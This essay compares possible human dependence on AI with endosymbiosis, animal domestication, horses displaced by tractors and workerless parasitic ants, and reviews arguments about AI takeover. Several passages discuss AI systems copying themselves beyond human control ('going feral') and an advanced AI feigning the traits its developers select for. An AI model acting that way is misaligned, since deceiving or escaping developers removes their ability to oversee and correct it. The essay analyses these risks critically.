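The victim's population fell from 4,500 before the partnership to 2,531 at the end, a loss of almost half. The victim also became dependent on the exploiter, and removing the exploiter at that point would reduce the victim's population to 212. The exploiter gained without becoming dependent on the victim. To an ecologist who arrived at the end and saw only the effect of removal, the partnership would seem to help the victim a great deal.

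In 1972 the biologist Kwang Jeon reported a similar case in laboratory amoebae infected with bacteria. At first the amoebae grew much faster without the bacteria. Before they adapted to the infection, 93% of amoeba clones were viable without bacteria. Afterwards only 7% were viable without them, compared with 82% with them. The amoebae had come to need the bacteria but were no better off than before the infection.

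Here the host came to depend on the organism inside it. *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) calls such relationships addictive because the endosymbiont becomes part of the host's basic processes and creates a need the host did not have before. People could likewise come to depend on AI systems that began as tools inside human institutions.

### When exploitation becomes a shared interest

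Partners can come to share interests even if one exploited the other at first. If a captive passes from a host to its offspring and cannot live elsewhere, it leaves descendants only when the host does, so anything that helps the host reproduce also helps the captive. Brockhurst and colleagues argue that joint inheritance and dependence together strongly align the partners' interests. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, report that new endosymbionts of insects and their relatives tend to be parasites, but that joint inheritance favours evolution towards mutual benefit. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study of 42 kinds of bacteria that now help their hosts, which inferred that 32 began as parasites and 9 as mutualists.

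Sørensen and colleagues also count the end state of Law and Dieckmann's model as a mutualism, because the victim reproduces faster inside the partnership than it could outside. They acknowledge that the victim would do best if it never met the exploiter. The disagreement is about whether to compare the victim's situation with leaving now or with the partnership never having formed.

Being inherited together does not always align the partners' interests. *Chlorella* pass from a *Paramecium* to its daughter cells, yet they did better alone in the experiment. Captive *Polynucleobacter* cannot live outside *Euplotes*, but the host can replace them with bacteria from the surrounding water, so it can survive the decline of any particular lineage. Mitochondria are in a stronger position because cells cannot get new ones from outside.

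Partners may also come to need each other long before they reproduce as a unit. In a model from *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses* (Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale, 2025), mutual dependence evolved faster than joint reproduction, and the partners did not always merge completely. While they depended on each other but still reproduced separately, neither could easily leave, but one could still gain at the other's expense.

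Captive algae might still outnumber their free relatives. Lowe and colleagues grew algae alone, without predators, and they note that hosts might protect algae from enemies in nature. Suppose a free alga produces eight cells in a week and a captive produces two. The free alga does better in a safe flask, but in a pond where viruses and predators kill nine in ten free cells, it leaves an average of 0.8 survivors, while a captive that its host fully protects leaves two. Mitochondria are the most successful example by this measure, since the bacterium they came from has descendants in almost every animal, plant and fungus.

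### Applying the distinction to people

If humans and AI became unable to survive without each other, that would not show that humans had benefited. Suppose a country lets AI systems run its power grid, water supply and food deliveries, and stops training people to do these jobs. Forty years later, switching the systems off would cause a disaster, but that would not show that AI had made people's lives better, just as the victim's collapse without its exploiter does not show that the exploiter helped it. People might be much better off than their grandparents, but one would have to compare their lives to find out.

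Comparing people who use AI with people who refuse it would also be misleading. If employers, banks and hospitals all came to require AI, those who refused would do badly even if everyone had been better off before the change. Biologists can rarely compare a population with its ancestors, because they usually don't have the ancestral population. But people could compare their lives before and after they came to depend on AI, because they have records of how they lived before.

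*Euplotes* also suggests that an essential role might not protect humans. It cannot live without *Polynucleobacter*, but it can do without any particular lineage of them. An AI-run system that needed some people might likewise have little reason to look after any particular group if others could take their place.

The comparison with microbes is limited because biologists measure a microbe's benefit by how many descendants it leaves. By that measure, someone who happily chooses to have no children has failed. A population can also grow while its members' lives get worse, as with the penned goats. A human version of the *Paramecium* experiment would therefore need to measure health, freedom and life satisfaction, and people could gain on one of these while losing on another.

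## Dogs, foxes and farm animals: bred to live under another species

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who was then a sheep farmer. Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that people would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off than in their present wild state, because they treat their own animals kindly on the whole. He even thought that eating meat had added far more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away.

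Butler expected machines to be kind to people because they would need people to feed them, repair them, recycle their dead parts and, above all, build new machines. If people died out, the machines would be as badly off as Britons would be if every other animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped.

Butler weakens this premise in the letter. He first writes that humans will always be the ones who make new machines, then admits that machines might eventually reproduce by themselves, since people have an interest in giving them that ability. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine and adds that if this is already impossible, human servitude has begun.

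Butler expanded the letter in 1865 and used the idea again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, the comparison with horses and dogs appears in a treatise by a thinker in an imaginary country that has given up its machines. The thinker says many people seem ready to accept such a future, and calls it dishonourable. He expects the machines to rule "with a rod of iron", though they will still have reason to treat people well. Both versions allow that people might live comfortably under machines, but the thinker in *Erewhon* adds that comfort would not make up for the loss of standing.

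Butler may not have meant any of this seriously. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he said he meant the chapter on machines only to show how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition. Biologists can still check the facts about domestication that his comparison depends on.

### How domestication works

Domestication often began without a plan. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks (2024) explains in *Smaller brains?* that wolves started to live near people about 30,000 years ago, and that people chased away or killed the more reactive ones. The calmer wolves stayed near the food and had more young, and this selection began to produce dogs.

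Chickens have a similar history. Their ancestors, red junglefowl, came to human settlements because of dry rice farming. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 500 years passed before people regularly ate them. The early relationship therefore gave little hint that the birds would become a regular source of food.

People later took control of breeding in many species. They chose which animals would mate, and so could select for milk, wool, speed or appearance. A standard formula in genetics, the breeder's equation, gives the expected change from one generation to the next:

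R = h² × S

Here S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population average, and h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. R is the resulting difference between their offspring's average and the original population average. Suppose a population's friendliness averages 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, a breeder uses only animals that average 7, and the heritability is 0.3. The next generation should average 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.9. The formula gives the same answer if the unfriendly animals starve instead, because it does not matter why only some animals breed.

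Lord and colleagues therefore define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that people have created, whether or not people control the population. They call a population domestic if it could not sustain itself outside that environment. By this definition, horses are not domestic, because herds persist in the wild, but bed bugs probably are. Most dogs are domestic even though 76–83% of them live outside direct human control, choose their own mates and eat what they find around people.

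The definition applies only to other species living around humans, so using it for humans under AI means swapping the roles. People could then become domestic without AI deciding who had children, if they adapted to a world run by AI until they could no longer sustain themselves without it. In that case they would be more like street dogs than racehorses, whose breeding humans control.

### The Siberian foxes

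The best-known attempt to repeat domestication began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed foxes for tameness alone. Domestic mammals often share traits such as white patches, floppy ears and curled tails, and Belyaev suspected that these were side effects of selection for behaviour. Lyudmila Trut worked with Belyaev in Siberia and ran the experiment after he died in 1985.

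The researchers started with 100 female and 30 male foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers scored the foxes for tameness at seven or eight months and bred the tamest, typically no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and allowed them little other contact with people, so any change across generations had to come mainly from inheritance.

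By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the researchers had to add a new top category, the "elite". These foxes sought out people, whimpered for attention, and sniffed and licked the experimenters as dogs do. Trut reported in 1999 how common they had become:

| Generation | Share of pups in the elite category |
|---|---|
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

White patches, floppy ears and curled tails began to appear after eight to ten generations, as Belyaev had predicted.

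Some of the traits that seemed to arise in the Siberian experiment were already present in the foxes' ancestors. In 2020 Lord, Larson and two colleagues traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs taken on those farms decades before the experiment show foxes with white patches and foxes that let people handle them. A small breeding population could have made these traits more common by chance.

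The criticism weakens the claim about side effects much more than the claim about tameness. From 1970 the Siberian team also bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and the two lines came to behave in opposite ways, so selection clearly changed how the foxes responded to humans. But the experiment did not start with wild animals, so it may make domestication look faster than it is. Lord and colleagues also note that foxes that escape from fur farms can still thrive in the wild, so fur farming did not make foxes dependent on people.

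### Smaller brains

Many domestic mammals have smaller brains than their wild relatives of the same body size. The zoologist Dieter Kruska found that the brain was about a third smaller in pigs and about a quarter smaller in sheep. In 2021 Ana Balcarcel and colleagues measured skulls and found that cattle had brains about a quarter smaller, relative to body size, than aurochs, the extinct wild oxen from which cattle descend. Bullfighting cattle, which people handle little and select for aggression, had larger brains than dairy cattle, which people handle every day.

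One explanation is that an animal with a human protector needs less brain tissue for detecting and reacting to danger. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection may reduce what an animal no longer needs. Similarly, the ancestors of mitochondria lost genes once the host did the same work.

The foxes do not fit this explanation well. Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned 30 fox brains from the Siberian experiment and reported in 2021 that both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. Selection for tameness therefore does not always shrink the brain, at least over a few dozen generations.

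Comparisons with wild animals are also weakened because today's wild populations have evolved since the split, so they may be a poor substitute for the ancestor. Lord and colleagues raise this problem for domestication research in general. The cattle study partly avoids it by using aurochs. Even so, a smaller brain is not necessarily less capable. A dog may be worse than a wolf at hunting in a pack but better at following a person's pointing finger.

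### More animals, worse lives

By the measure of numbers, domestic animals have been enormously successful. Humans, livestock and pets make up 94% of the total weight of the world's mammals, Lord and colleagues report. The estimate they cite, which Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published in 2023, gives these approximate weights:

| Group | Total weight, in millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
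| Humans | 390 |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |

Livestock outweigh all wild land mammals by about thirty to one. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, while the last known member of their wild ancestor species, the aurochs, died in Poland in 1627.

These figures cover only mammals, so they leave out chickens, the most numerous farm animal. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them broilers, the type raised for meat. In a study published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues gave the same feed to chickens from three periods of breeding and weighed them at 56 days.

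| Breeding line dating from | Average weight at 56 days |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g |

Because the feed was the same, most of the difference came from breeding. Such rapid growth strains a bird's legs and heart. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues published a survey of about 51,000 British broilers. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk.

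The parents of broilers have the same appetite as their offspring but must live long enough to breed, and birds that eat freely become too heavy to reproduce well. Farmers therefore restrict their feed, often to less than half of what the birds would choose to eat while growing. These chickens can be hungry for much of their lives because breeders selected for a large appetite.

Broilers are strong evidence against Butler's premise. The poultry industry depends completely on chickens, yet it does not treat each chicken well. A farmer needs a flock to gain weight cheaply, and a lame bird can still gain weight. Dependence protects the subordinate only in ways that matter to whoever is in charge. Machines that needed people to repair them would have a reason to keep enough people alive and able to work, but not necessarily to keep them happy.

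Domestication does not make every animal's life worse. Most wild junglefowl chicks probably die young, and wild animals often suffer hunger, disease and attack. Many pet dogs live longer and more comfortably than wolves. How an animal fares depends on what people keep it for, and Butler assumed that this purpose would usually be compatible with the animal's happiness.

### Did the animals gain from the bargain?

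The journalist Stephen Budiansky defended a version of Butler's optimism in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992). He argued that some animals chose domestication, in an evolutionary sense. Those that lived near people got food and protection, and they prospered while many of their wild relatives declined or died out. He saw domestication as a successful survival strategy for both sides rather than something people simply imposed.

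The history of wolves and chickens supports the claim that animals often approached humans first. It is harder to establish whether both sides benefited. Lord and colleagues point out that biologists would have to count every effect on each species, and even the effects on humans were mixed. Farming gave people more food, but it also brought worse teeth and new diseases such as measles, which probably came from a cattle virus.

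Another objection to the idea of a bargain, made by the philosopher Clare Palmer in 1997, is that a contract requires parties who can understand its terms and agree to them. The wolves that first approached a camp could not have agreed to the breeding of bulldogs thousands of years later. Budiansky's claim could survive this objection if "chose" meant only that the animals left more descendants, but it would then be no better evidence about their welfare than the number of broilers is.

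Breeding can also change the preferences that anyone would use to judge the bargain. In 2001 Karin Schütz and Per Jensen gave red junglefowl and domestic chickens a choice between freely available food and food they had to search for. The junglefowl searched more, so an enclosure with a full feeding trough might frustrate a junglefowl more than a domestic hen.

Suppose wild birds would rate life in such an enclosure at 2 out of 10, and their descendants, after a hundred generations of breeding, rate it at 8. The descendants' contentment is real, and taking them back to the forest might be cruel. But the rating rose because breeding changed the birds while the enclosure stayed the same, so it does not show that their ancestors gained by entering.

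A defender of the bargain can reply that no one has to judge it by the ancestors' preferences either. If the descendants live well by their own standards, nobody now alive is worse off. This reply is reasonable for animals whose preferences match what is good for them, but much weaker for broilers, whose appetite contributes to their lameness.

The same problem would arise if people became content under AI after it had shaped what they wanted. Asking them whether they were satisfied would be useful, but it would not settle whether their grandparents had made a good choice. Unlike junglefowl, people can at least decide in advance which changes in their wants they would accept.

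### Why a dog and its owner remain two individuals

Domestication can give one species great control over another without the two becoming one evolutionary individual. *What's in a name?* (Gruber, 2019) proposes a test for when a microbe inside a cell has become an organelle. The partners count as one species once their breeding is coupled, so that the same number of individuals from each side breed and neither can split into new species alone. Mitochondria pass because they reach the next generation only when their host cells reproduce.

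Gruber's test for cells also works for a dog and its owner. A dog can have eight puppies in a year when its owner has no children, and the puppies may go to eight other households. The owner may later have a child who never keeps a dog. Natural selection can therefore favour a dog without favouring its owner, and their offspring do not inherit the pairing.

Controlled breeding does not change this. A sheep breeder who chooses every mate decides which sheep genes are passed on, but the breeder's own genes are passed on separately. Even broiler chickens, which depend on people to manage their reproduction, have not merged with humans into a single individual.

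Because domestic animals reproduce separately from humans, some can return to living independently. Australia's dingoes, for example, descend from domestic dogs and evolved to live without people. Other domestic animals would find this much harder. Some dog breeds rarely produce healthy pups without a vet's help, according to Lord and colleagues, and a broiler chicken would be unlikely to survive long in a forest. People under AI could likewise keep having children in the ordinary way and still be unable to live without AI.

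### How AI might change human evolution

Brooks applies the comparison to human genes. The wolves changed because people unintentionally affected which of them survived and bred, and AI might similarly affect which people have children. Dating apps already influence who meets whom. Virtual friends could make some people less interested in human partners, or make their descendants less lonely without human company.

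Brooks writes that human brains have shrunk over recent millennia as writing and shared knowledge reduced how much each person had to remember. Brooks predicts that AI could speed up this trend by taking over more of this remembering. Smaller brains would make birth safer for mothers and babies. Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways* (2024) lists other predictions from Brooks's paper, including selection on attention spans, personality types and susceptibility to mood disorders.

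Brooks also considers a harmful version of the relationship. A social media platform may begin as a useful way to stay in touch and later take up so much of its users' attention that they lose sleep and time with other people. If the most susceptible users had fewer children as a result, later generations might become better at resisting such platforms. Evolution would then make people less manageable, the opposite of what happened to wolves.

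These predictions are speculative, as Brooks acknowledges. Their starting point, that human brains have recently shrunk, is also disputed. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed fossil and modern skulls in 2022 and found no clear evidence of it. Selection for safer births may also have weakened where caesarean sections are widely available.

The breeder's equation suggests that any genetic change would probably be slow. Suppose that friendliness towards AI slightly affected how many children people had, so that parents averaged 4.05 for friendliness when the whole population averaged 4. With the same heritability of 0.3, the average would rise by 0.015 per generation. Matching the 0.9 increase that the animal breeder in the earlier example achieved in one generation would take 60 generations, or about 1,600 years. People could learn to be dependent and compliant much sooner than that.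 Brooks also expects the genetic effects to be small compared with the immediate effects on people's lives and culture.

### AI as the domesticated party

The analogy can also be reversed, with people as the breeders and AI systems as the animals. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, uses this version to answer a 2023 argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection, because they vary, some spread more than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Since natural selection usually favours selfishness, he expects advanced AI to become selfish and power-seeking.

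Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets these minimal conditions for selection. The traits that selection favours depend on who does the selecting and what they want. Dog breeding meets the same conditions and has often produced meek and obedient animals. A dog that attacks people may be put down or kept from breeding, so aggression lowers its chances of leaving descendants.

Boudry and Friederich's criterion for domestication is control of reproduction. By this standard, AI systems were still domesticated when the two wrote, because people decided which systems to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would go feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among feral systems could favour selfish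 ones and endanger people.

They also warn that domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to be as lethal as possible while fully controlling which ones it copied. Breeders also don't always understand what they are producing, and developers who cannot see how an AI system works are in a similar position. Farmers bred plants for centuries without knowing about DNA, and some new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

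A more serious difference from dogs is that an advanced AI system might work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need to be somewhat selfish to do this, so the objection is partly circular. This is a fair answer to the claim that natural selection would create selfishness, but it is less reassuring about safety, because selfishness could arise in some other way and then escape the developers' notice. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does not rule out other catastrophes involving deceptive AI.

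Whether an AI system counts as feral also depends on the definition. Suppose one copied itself across the internet without permission but still needed power stations and computer chips that people maintained. Boudry and Friederich would call it feral because people no longer controlled its reproduction. By the standard Lord and colleagues use for organisms, it would resemble a street dog, which breeds freely but still needs people. People could in principle take away the AI's power and chips, although cutting off the power might harm them too.

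Both versions of the analogy could be true for a time. Developers might control which AI systems are copied while most people come to depend on those systems for work, money and advice. AI would then count as domesticated if the test is controlled reproduction, and people would be moving towards domestication if the test is dependence.

### The hope of being kept as pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of a future under computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky treated being a pet as the good outcome, which raises the separate questions of whether AI would want to keep people and whether people should want to be kept.

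Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI would want to keep people around. They compare people to horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Most horses disappeared after cars replaced them, and the rest survive largely because people like them. By the same reasoning, people would survive under a superintelligent AI only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not stay useful, because the AI could find more efficient uses for the same matter and energy. They also think an AI built in a race would be unlikely to care about people even slightly.

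The argument applies to pets because an owner who loves an animal may still replace it. The website suggests that horses would have declined even further if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. An AI that enjoyed human company might prefer an artificial companion, or humans it had altered to suit its tastes.

People are fond of bulldogs, but breeding for a large head and a flat face has made it hard for the dogs to breathe and give birth. A British survey published in 2010 found that more than 80% of bulldog litters were delivered by caesarean section. Owners' affection is part of the cause, because it creates demand for puppies with the same faces. For people to live well under an AI, it would have to care how their lives went, not just like having them around.

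The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was already uneasy about relying on a superior's goodwill. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) writes that "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility" and asks readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals, though he never mentions pets. He considers some of the cruder physical abuses implausible. In his example of a bad outcome, minds roughly equal to human ones work as components of larger systems, some with a single-minded devotion that would look like mental illness today. These minds would probably not be flesh-and-blood humans, but they might be the closest thing to humans left.

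Vinge's best case also includes unaltered people who receive "benign treatment", perhaps while believing they are the masters. He mentions a rule, attributed to the mathematician I. J. Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge finds the rule wonderful but says it is hard to explain what a superior would gain by following it. People's treatment of chickens would be a poor precedent if they hoped that AI would follow such a rule.

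In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) objects to being a pet even if the owner is kind. He draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests, even if that power is never used. A dog can roam the house only for as long as its owner allows, and people under a benevolent superintelligence would be in the same position.

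Sparrow argues that even if an AI consulted people before acting, they would be free only if they could stop it when its reasons failed to convince them, as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. A superintelligence that could defeat any such attempt would still be their master. He concludes that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce such a system.

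Someone who cares only about welfare could reject this conclusion and accept a comfortable life without control, but would still have a reason to want the power to resist, because kind treatment can end. In Butler's letter, people keep some of this power because the machines cannot build their successors without them. People would lose it once the machines could reproduce without human help.

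## Horses after the engine, and other subordinates no longer needed

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need people to build them. That need would protect people only until something else could build the machines. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, as engines took over their work. Something else also took over the work of mitochondria in the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which has lost them, and of workers in some ant species, which no longer have any.

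### Working horses in the United States

In 1915, 26,493,000 horses and mules were working on American farms, according to the journalist Annie Lowrey, quoted by DeLong (2026) in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*. The figures below for later years come from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a US Department of Agriculture report.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
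|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

The decline sped up from about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year after 1950. Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

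Tractors worked faster and cost less to run than horses and mules. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South that found they cut the operating cost per acre by up to half on some tasks. Horses and mules lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms that could not justify buying a tractor. But in 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year.

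Many of the unwanted animals went to slaughter. In 1940, inspected plants killed a number for animal food equal to 6% of that year's fall in the number of them on farms. From 1948 to 1958 that figure averaged about 40%, and most of the meat became dog and cat food.

Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* dates the low point to 1960, at just over three million animals, while Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* places it in the 1970s. Numbers have since partly recovered, largely because people keep horses for riding, showing and racing. Cowboy Way gives an undated estimate of 10.3 million horses, and the American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated 7.2 million in 2017. These figures include horses kept off farms, so comparing them with the older counts exaggerates the recovery. By Lowrey's count, only 700,000 were still working on farms a century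 after 1915.

### How a helpful machine became a rival

Early machines made horses more useful. A better plough let a horse do more in a day, and railways brought goods that horses then hauled from the station. Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with ploughs and horses. They call them substitutes if one can take the other's place, as tractors did with horses.

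A farmer has a financial reason to keep a horse only while

C < min(V, T)

Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to keep and does work worth $150 a year to the farmer. A better plough raises the value of that work to $200. Then a tractor arrives that can do the same work for $180 a year, and this cost falls by $10 each year. After eight years, the tractor costs the same as the horse. After nine, it costs $90, and the farmer loses $10 a year by keeping the horse, even though the horse is as strong as ever.

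On one farm, steady progress in machines can therefore suddenly end a horse's usefulness. Across the country the change took about four decades because farms reached that point at different times. Horses first lost the heavy work that needed several animals at once and kept lighter jobs such as planting for longer.

### Applying the comparison to human workers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this history to people, arguing that wages could fall below what a person needs to stay alive if machines greatly reduced the demand for human labour. He notes that many horses were made into dog food, bone meal, leather and glue. He thinks the surviving horses are an inexact guide to the future of human jobs because people cannot yet buy an artificial horse that fully replaces a real one, a point Yudkowsky and Soares also make.

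Csorba's slaughter figures support Bostrom's account of what happened to the horses, but some retellings overstate how fast the population collapsed. A Fourmilab review of Bostrom's book says only 2 million horses remained by the early 1950s, while the Department of Agriculture counted about 7 million horses and mules in 1951.

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used the comparison in "Horses", a 2025 essay that Pesce quotes in *The Weeking #4*. In 2024, much of Jones's job was answering technical questions from new employees. Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 a month. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions people used to ask Jones had disappeared.

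Jones argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries but caught up with horses suddenly, and that AI may do the same to people. The essay exaggerates the speed of the horses' decline. Jones writes that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but the department's counts of horses and mules fell by 59% in those years. A fall of 87% took 38 years, from 1920 to 1958.

Jones lost a task but could move on to other work. Lowrey notes that horses did not take factory jobs. She suggests that workers ask whether they are like coal, which the steam engine put in greater demand, or like horses. A worker whose skills complement AI might earn more as AI spreads. But a complement can later become a substitute, as the Hoover Institution notes in its summary of a paper that uses horses as a model for people under AI. People might therefore benefit from AI at first and become obsolete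 later.

### Why people are better protected than horses

The main reply is that people, unlike horses, own property, vote and buy what businesses sell. A horse couldn't own the tractor that replaced it and live on the income from hiring it out. Bostrom similarly notes that people who own shares or land can have an income without working. Someone whose $10,000 in shares grew a hundredfold would have $1 million even if nobody wanted to hire them, though someone with no property and no wage would have nothing.

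Voters could close this gap by taxing the profits from AI and paying everyone an income. That would depend on governments still answering to voters, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' work might be less inclined to. Being customers would protect people only if they had money, and those without wages would have to get it from property or public payments.

Another reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it pays to specialise in what one does relatively well. Even if AI were better than people at everything, people would still have work as long as AI systems were scarce, because those systems would be best used for the tasks where their lead was greatest. A critic in the online discussion *What about the horses* answers that AI would not stay scarce, because for the price of a minimum-wage worker an employer could run additional AI systems that did the job much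 better.

The history of horses supports the critic. For a time, farmers with few tractors used horses for the lighter jobs, but they later bought more tractors. Comparative advantage may keep people in work during a transition, but it does not guarantee a wage they can live on. Property and votes are better protection, though both depend on laws that someone has to enforce.

### A cell without mitochondria

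Biologists once thought that every complex cell had some form of mitochondria, which made them seem impossible to replace. In places with little oxygen, mitochondria often shrink and stop supplying energy, but cells usually keep them for other jobs, such as assembling iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to work.

In *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016) reported the first eukaryote known to lack mitochondria, *Monocercomonoides*, which lives in the guts of animals. They searched its genome and found no genes for the characteristic proteins of mitochondria, such as those that bring other proteins inside. To check that their method could detect a compartment nobody had seen in these cells under a microscope, they also searched for proteins of the Golgi complex, which sorts proteins, and found many. They acknowledge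 that they could have missed a mitochondrion made of entirely different proteins, but they found no evidence of one.

*Monocercomonoides* descends from cells that had mitochondria. Its ancestors adapted to low oxygen and began to make all their energy in the fluid outside the mitochondria. They also acquired bacterial genes for another way to assemble iron–sulphur clusters in that fluid. This made the mitochondria's own assembly system unnecessary, and the cells lost it. *Euplotes* replaces its captive bacteria with others of the same kind, but the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* took over the mitochondria's work themselves.

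This replacement alone did not eliminate the mitochondria. *Paratrimastix*, a free-living relative, has the same bacterial system but retains a reduced mitochondrion. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, suggest why. In *Paratrimastix*, the organelle still provides chemical groups that the cell uses to regenerate methionine, an amino acid. *Monocercomonoides* and two related species have lost this cycle, possibly because they moved into animal guts. Losing it may have left their mitochondria with no essential function. The researchers date the loss of the organelle to about 100 million years ago.

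A minor function can be enough to preserve an organelle. The reduced mitochondria of the human parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* no longer supply energy, and the parasite probably assembles its iron–sulphur clusters outside them. It still keeps these mitochondria, probably because they make compounds it needs to form protective cysts, as Karnkowska and Hampl (2016) explain in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*.

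### Ants without workers

Worker ants find food, dig the nest and raise the young. A colony cannot survive without this work, but some species get it from the workers of another species. *Novel Insights Into the Life History, Taxonomy, Host Use, and Biogeography* (Rabeling, Casadei-Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 400 known ant species exploit other ants' colonies and that this way of life has evolved at least 91 times. About 100 species live inside their hosts' nests, and most of these produce no workers (*Two new species of socially parasitic Nylanderia ants*).

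Rabeling and colleagues studied one of them, *Acromyrmex argentinus*, in South America. Its queens live in the nests of other leaf-cutting ants, whose workers raise the parasite's young. The young all become males or potential queens. One nest in Uruguay contained 961 parasites, including 724 young queens with wings. The researchers found no fertile host queen, so nothing could replace the host workers as they died. The host colony died within three weeks of being discovered.

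A species may be able to lose its workers very quickly. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes mutants found in a laboratory colony of clonal raider ants. This species normally has no queens, and its workers lay eggs that develop without fertilisation. The mutants were about the size of workers but had wings and other features of queens. Their genomes suggest the change happened only a few generations earlier, probably in a single step.

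The mutants laid about twice as many eggs as normal ants but joined fewer raids for food. All of them survived emerging from their pupal skins when they made up 10% or less of the pupae, but only about half did when they made up more than half. They could therefore do well as a minority among normal workers, much as parasites do in a host colony. The experiment shows that a lineage need not lose its workers gradually, but it does not prove that wild parasites began this way.

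Every known ant species without workers is a parasite. Such species stop producing their own workers only because they have access to another species' workers, which they then cannot live without. They can also lose abilities that only workers used. *Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species* reports that three parasites had lost genes that their hosts kept, particularly genes for detecting smells.

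### Which human jobs would be hard to replace?

In all three cases, the subordinate became dispensable once something else did its job.

| Subordinate | Its job | Replacement | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses | Pulling machinery and loads | Tractors and trucks | Numbers collapsed, then partly recovered |
| Mitochondria in *Monocercomonoides* | Assembling iron–sulphur clusters | Enzymes acquired from bacteria | Disappeared completely |
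| Workers in some parasitic ants | Finding food and raising young | Workers of the host species | The species stopped producing them |

These cases differ greatly in their moral stakes because a horse can suffer on the way to a slaughterhouse, while an organelle cannot suffer. It is uncertain whether ants can suffer, but a species can lose its workers without any being killed, because its eggs develop into something else. People can suffer, as horses can, so how they became unnecessary would matter as well as whether they did. A population that shrank because people chose to have fewer children would be morally very different from one that shrank through hunger.

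In Rainey and Hochberg's composite, people would provide energy, physical bodies and reproduction. At the end of 2026, AI still depends on people to build power stations, make computer chips and repair machines, so Butler's premise holds until robots can do this work. People cannot count on skilled thinking to keep them needed either, since AI systems already write software and prove difficult theorems.

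Only people can have human children, but this makes them essential only to a system that needs humans for something else. An AI system that could copy itself and build its own hardware could continue without any human births.

People could remain needed even if AI were better than them at most things. The remnant mitochondria in *Entamoeba* probably survive because they still do one minor job. But a job keeps only as many individuals as it requires, and leisure riding supports far fewer horses than farming once did.

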